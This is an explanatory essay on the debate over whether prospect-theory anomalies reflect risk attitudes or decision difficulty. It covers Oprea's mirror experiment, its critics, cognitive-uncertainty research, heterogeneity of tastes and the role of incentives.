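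The example in the table shows the same split between mean and median. Any careless minority moves the mean, but the median for ten boxes of $25 stays at $2.50 until more than 56 per cent of people answer at random. Two random answers come out in the wrong order about half the time. If the 12.4 per cent rate of incoherent valuations applies to a single pair, and attentive people always get the order right, about a quarter of the error-free group could have been answering at random. That would raise their mean for ten boxes of $25 from $2.50 to $5 and leave the median unchanged.

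Oprea also points out that about three quarters of the deviations run in the direction of prospect theory, whether or not the people who made errors are included. But random answers would produce at least as high a share, roughly 82 per cent over the eight fourfold tasks. For example, when ten boxes contain $25, about 90 per cent of random answers are above the correct value, and when 25 boxes do, about 75 per cent are.

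In *Reply to Data Colada*, Oprea accepts that such behaviour can produce the pattern and says that mirrors were designed to measure it. People who respond to a tiresome task by clicking near the middle of the list are reacting to its difficulty. Much of the dispute is therefore about what to call the behaviour.

The disagreement about earlier experiments is more substantial. If incoherent answers were about seven times as common in Oprea's data, we can't use them to tell how much carelessness contributed to the original findings. One reason to think it contributed little is that Tversky and Kahneman's figure of $14 for a 5 per cent chance of $100 was a median, which a few random answers would hardly move.

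### Did people think the mirrors were lotteries?

Confusion about the payment rule would be a more serious problem than carelessness. If a participant believed that a mirror was a lottery, their valuation would reflect their attitude to risk and would not be evidence about difficulty.

The training questions give some evidence on this. They described 50 boxes with $16 and 50 with nothing, and people had to give the chance of earning $16, $8, $4 and $0. For the mirror, the correct answers are 100 per cent for $8 and zero for the rest. People had to retry wrong answers until they got them right, and earned nothing extra for being right the first time.

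Errors on the mirror questions fell by more than half from the first to the last, where people made slightly fewer errors than on the question about $4. The chance of $4 is zero under both rules, so confusing the rules can't cause an error there, and the remaining errors probably came from inattention. Only 10 per cent of participants gave answers that fit the confusion on all three of the other mirror questions.

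Oprea adds that people who made more training errors deviated more in both lotteries and mirrors. Someone who mistook a mirror for a lottery would misjudge only the mirror, so the similar rise in both suggests low effort. This is good evidence that most people had understood the rule by the time they started, but it doesn't show that they applied it afterwards.

The critics' filter also has a weakness. Participants had to work out an average to get the mirror questions right at the first attempt, and valuing a mirror requires the same calculation. Keeping only those who succeeded selects people who are able and willing to do it, so their mirror valuations were bound to look better than the typical participant's. Their lottery valuations are more informative. Most of them still valued lotteries as prospect theory predicts, even though they could clearly work out averages.

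That favours risk attitudes as the explanation for careful people's choices, but it isn't conclusive. Oprea cites a 2019 study by Alejandro Martínez-Marquina and colleagues, in which people made more mistakes in a bidding task when the value of the object was uncertain than when they were sure to get its expected value. The difference was 20 percentage points. Risk can make a problem harder to think through, so a gap between lotteries and mirrors may reflect this extra difficulty as well as risk attitudes.

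### Asking for a choice instead of a price

Asking people to make a single choice, such as between $2.50 for sure and a 10 per cent chance of $25, can reduce the problem of careless answers. Random answers then pull the share choosing each option towards one half, so they can weaken a preference for long shots but can't create one.

George Wu, who co-wrote the critique, ran such an experiment in 2025. According to Data Colada, people took more risks with unlikely gains than with likely ones when the options were lotteries, but showed no such difference with mirrors. The support for prospect theory was imperfect, since only half the participants took the 10 per cent lottery. But random answers would not produce a difference between lotteries and mirrors.

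A follow-up by Ferdinand Vieider conflicts with Wu's results. Oprea reports that Vieider also used simple choices but found almost the same behaviour with mirrors as with lotteries, and that few participants preferred obviously worse options. This conflict is harder to dismiss than the original dispute because the usual objection to price lists applies to neither study. A study that varied the instructions but kept the choices the same could show whether wording explains the conflict.

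Banki and colleagues revised their comment in July 2025, and Oprea has promised a fuller reply once a version of it is published.

### Would it count against prospect theory?

Suppose that mirrors do produce the fourfold pattern among people who understand them. Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, accepts Oprea's basic finding and argues that it supports prospect theory, though many readers thought it refuted the theory. Kahneman and Tversky based their 1979 paper on general principles of perception, such as that people notice changes more than levels and become less sensitive as changes grow. These principles apply to brightness and temperature as well as to money, so we should expect similar patterns in choices without risk. Kahneman and Tversky also described the resulting choices as unacceptable by normative standards, so showing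 that the pattern involves mistakes doesn't contradict them.

Wakker traces much of the misunderstanding to the word "preference". Economists usually infer preferences from whatever people choose, mistakes included. Oprea uses the word only for rankings that reflect a person's real interests, and explains this in a footnote. The claim that the anomalies aren't risk preferences repeats what Kahneman and Tversky already said, if we use Oprea's definition. On the usual definition it is false, because people do choose this way when they face risk, even if they also do so when there is no risk.

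Oprea's later statements are close to Wakker's view. The *Reply to Data Colada* presents the experiment as support for one of two traditional readings of prospect theory, that the theory describes the shortcuts people use rather than their tastes.

Whether the anomalies come from difficulty or from risk affects how advisers and policymakers should respond to them. An adviser should respect a person's choice to overpay for a long shot if they enjoy it, but correct them if they have misjudged its value. Oprea concludes that policy should not accommodate the anomalies. Wakker sees a use for prospect theory even if the anomalies are mistakes, because an analyst who can measure the distortion can remove it from the observed choices and recover what the person wants.

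### Asking people how sure they are

Work that doesn't use mirrors also provides evidence that difficulty affects lottery choices. Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber study cognitive uncertainty, a person's doubt about which decision is best for them given their own tastes. After each choice, they ask the person for the percentage chance that it really was their best decision. According to *A Note on "When Are Decisions Improvable?"* (Enke and Graeber, 2026), the central finding of this research is that people who are less sure respond less to the facts of the problem, such as the probabilities.

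One explanation is that unsure people move their answer towards some default. If the default for a $25 prize is the middle of the range, a person who gives it a weight of 30 per cent values the 10 per cent lottery at

0.7 × 2.50 + 0.3 × 12.50 = $5.50.

The same formula gives $19.50 for the 90 per cent lottery. Both values match the means in the earlier table, where 30 per cent of people answered at random, but here everybody's answer moves, so the median moves too. Difficulty could therefore explain Tversky and Kahneman's medians, even though a careless minority could not. But the correct median for mirrors in the error-free group suggests that most of those people didn't shift their answers in this way when there was no risk.

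Douglas Bernheim and colleagues have challenged the measure of cognitive uncertainty. They found that people who reported more of it were less likely to refuse small favourable bets and less prone to the common-ratio effect. In this effect, which is related to the Allais paradox, a preference for a sure amount reverses when the chances of both options shrink by the same factor. If both anomalies are mistakes and cognitive uncertainty detects mistakes, people who report more uncertainty should be more prone to both, not less.

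Enke and Graeber answer that nobody has established that either anomaly is a mistake, and that confidence is often a poor guide to accuracy. The finding is still a problem for theories that explain the refusal of small bets by the difficulty of thinking about them. Those theories might still hold if people feel certain because taking the sure amount spares them from evaluating the lottery.

Bernheim and colleagues also asked people why they were unsure. The most common reason was that they couldn't know what they would receive, which suggests that they had misread the question as one about luck. Enke and Graeber repeated the survey with 206 people and added a follow-up question. In 74 per cent of the 303 cases where someone gave that same main reason and answered the follow-up, the person said that not knowing the payoff made them unsure which choice was best. This supports the intended reading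 of the measure, though people may have misread the question in some of the other 26 per cent.

Repeated choices show a similar link between risk and difficulty. Enke and Graeber took 948 problems from a 2021 dataset in which people faced the same choice between a lottery and a sure amount five times in a row. The share of people who changed their choice at least once was higher when the lottery's payoffs were more spread out, with a correlation of 0.53. People may have switched more because these choices were harder, or because they were closer to indifferent between the two options. Enke and Graeber used only problems whose two options had similar average payoffs, but that doesn't guarantee that the options were similarly attractive.

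### Mixed tastes that look like difficulty

Researchers often pool choices from many people. Si (2026) shows in *Is Complexity the Problem?* that differences in taste can then look like difficulty, so it matters to repeat a choice with the same person.

In one of Si's examples, 84 per cent of choices favour KitKat over M&M's, 58 per cent favour M&M's over fruit snacks, and 61 per cent favour KitKat over fruit snacks. If all these people had the same tastes, and chose more consistently when the difference in utility was larger, KitKat should beat fruit snacks more than 84 per cent of the time. An analyst might conclude that chocolate and fruit are hard to compare. But the following mix of people, each with a firm ranking and no difficulty at all, produces the same numbers:

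| Share of people | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 58% | KitKat, M&M's, fruit snacks |
| 23% | Fruit snacks, KitKat, M&M's |
| 16% | Fruit snacks, M&M's, KitKat |
| 3% | KitKat, fruit snacks, M&M's |

Si works out which choice shares a mix of tastes can explain and which it can't. Suppose 90 per cent of choices favour A over B, 90 per cent favour B over C, and 60 per cent favour A over C. If everyone had a firm ranking, at least 80 per cent would have to rank A above B and B above C, and so would choose A over C. Si proves that this pattern is still impossible when people choose with some randomness, as long as the randomness depends only on differences in utility. Such data would therefore be evidence that A and C are hard to compare.

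Si applied the test to an experiment on snacks and another on judging how similar images are. In both, differences between people explained the data well without assuming any variation in difficulty. Neither experiment used lotteries, so the result is a reason for caution about studies that estimate the complexity of lotteries from pooled choices, but it isn't evidence against them. It doesn't affect the mirror experiment much, because a mirror has one correct value for everybody and differences in taste can't explain an error.

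### A few simple rules?

If people avoid difficulty with shortcuts, a few shortcuts might account for many of their choices. Seror (2026), in *How Many Mechanisms?*, tested this on three sets of lottery choices, from 686, 279 and 139 people, using eight rules with no parameters to estimate. The rules are to compare the worst payoffs, compare the best payoffs, compare the most likely payoffs, look at the payoffs that contrast most (salience), try to limit regret, try to limit disappointment, take the option on the left, and take the option on the right.

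A rule can explain a choice only if it recommends the chosen lottery. Seror assigned each person's choices to rules so as to concentrate them on as few rules as possible, and scored the concentration from 0 to 1. The left and right rules alone guarantee an average score of about 0.52, because every choice fits one or the other.

The scores exceeded this floor by an average of only 0.028, 0.006 and 0.015 in the three datasets, so there was little detectable structure. In the largest dataset, the salience rule alone recovered about 40 per cent of the excess. Adding a rule based on the most likely payoff raised this to 71 per cent, and adding a regret rule raised it to 82 per cent.

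Some of this structure could also arise if people weighed payoffs and probabilities in the usual way. In the largest dataset, 62 per cent of people had more concentrated choices than a fitted version of prospect theory predicts. That share fell to 23 per cent when Seror also allowed for chance differences in the problems each person faced. In the 139-person dataset the share was 14 per cent, and a model in which people compare payoffs with a personal reference point left only 1.4 per cent unexplained. The evidence for shortcuts is therefore clearest in one dataset. It also doesn't show whether people use them to save effort or simply because that is how they see the options.

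### Unable to do better, or unwilling to pay for it

Mirror errors are evidence that difficulty distorts valuation. Models in which thinking takes effort depend on a stronger claim, that people decide how accurate to be by weighing the benefit of accuracy against the effort it takes. Someone who can't value the boxes correctly however hard they try may give the same answers as someone who could but doesn't make the effort. Switching the payment rule from lottery to mirror doesn't separate these cases. It removes the risk, but it doesn't change the benefit of an accurate answer in a controlled way, or the effort needed to reach one.

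The incentives in Oprea's main version were so weak that someone comparing the reward with the effort might well not have tried to answer accurately. Participants had a 20 per cent chance of being paid for one random row of one list. Suppose someone values a $22.50 mirror at $18, and the list has 26 rows from $0 to $25. The five wrong choices would lose $12.50 in total, an average of 48 cents across the 26 rows. With errors of this size in every list, the expected loss for the session would be about 10 cents. Participants earned an average of $13.11 an hour, so that loss equalled about 26 seconds' pay, or about one second for each of the 28 lists they completed.

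An experimenter could test the stronger claim by varying the stakes. One version of the experiment gave 113 students incentives five times as large, and the fourfold pattern was substantially smaller in both lotteries and mirrors. The pattern was also 82 per cent as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, down from 97 per cent. For loss aversion, the figure fell from 80 per cent to 54 per cent. A trade-off between accuracy and effort predicts changes in this direction. But the students also had more training and probably more mathematical skill, so the higher stakes may not have caused the changes. By the same calculation, fivefold stakes would still justify only about five seconds of extra thought per list.

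Other results from the experiment are consistent with the trade-off but do not establish it. The anomalies were stronger in people who decided quickly, gave inconsistent answers to repeated tasks or did badly on a short reasoning test. These people might have chosen to save effort or been unable to do better. The version with four boxes made the sums easier but hardly changed the results, which is evidence against the idea that people were avoiding arithmetic. Oprea suggests that setting up the problem has a fixed cost, which would explain this result, but nobody has measured that cost separately.

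A better test would assign stakes at random within one group of people and make them large enough to matter. At 50 times the original stakes, careful answers would be worth almost $5 a session, or about 22 minutes of a participant's time. If people trade accuracy against effort, those with higher stakes should take longer and their mirror valuations should move towards the correct average. If people can't do better, neither should happen. The experimenter could also vary the effort required, for instance by giving some people a button that calculates the average of the boxes.

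Such a button should remove most mirror errors, but it may do little for lotteries. Oprea notes that in earlier studies, telling people a lottery's expected value hardly changed how they evaluated it. He suggests that they still have to work out how much risk they want to take, which is also hard. This is plausible, but it means the hard part of valuing a lottery may differ from the hard part of valuing its mirror. Raising the stakes would help because it gives people a reason to work on whichever part is hard. Mirror valuations should then approach the average, while lottery valuations should approach whatever each person wants after thinking it through. If the fourfold pattern persisted in lotteries after disappearing from mirrors, that would be evidence that part of it is a real attitude to risk.
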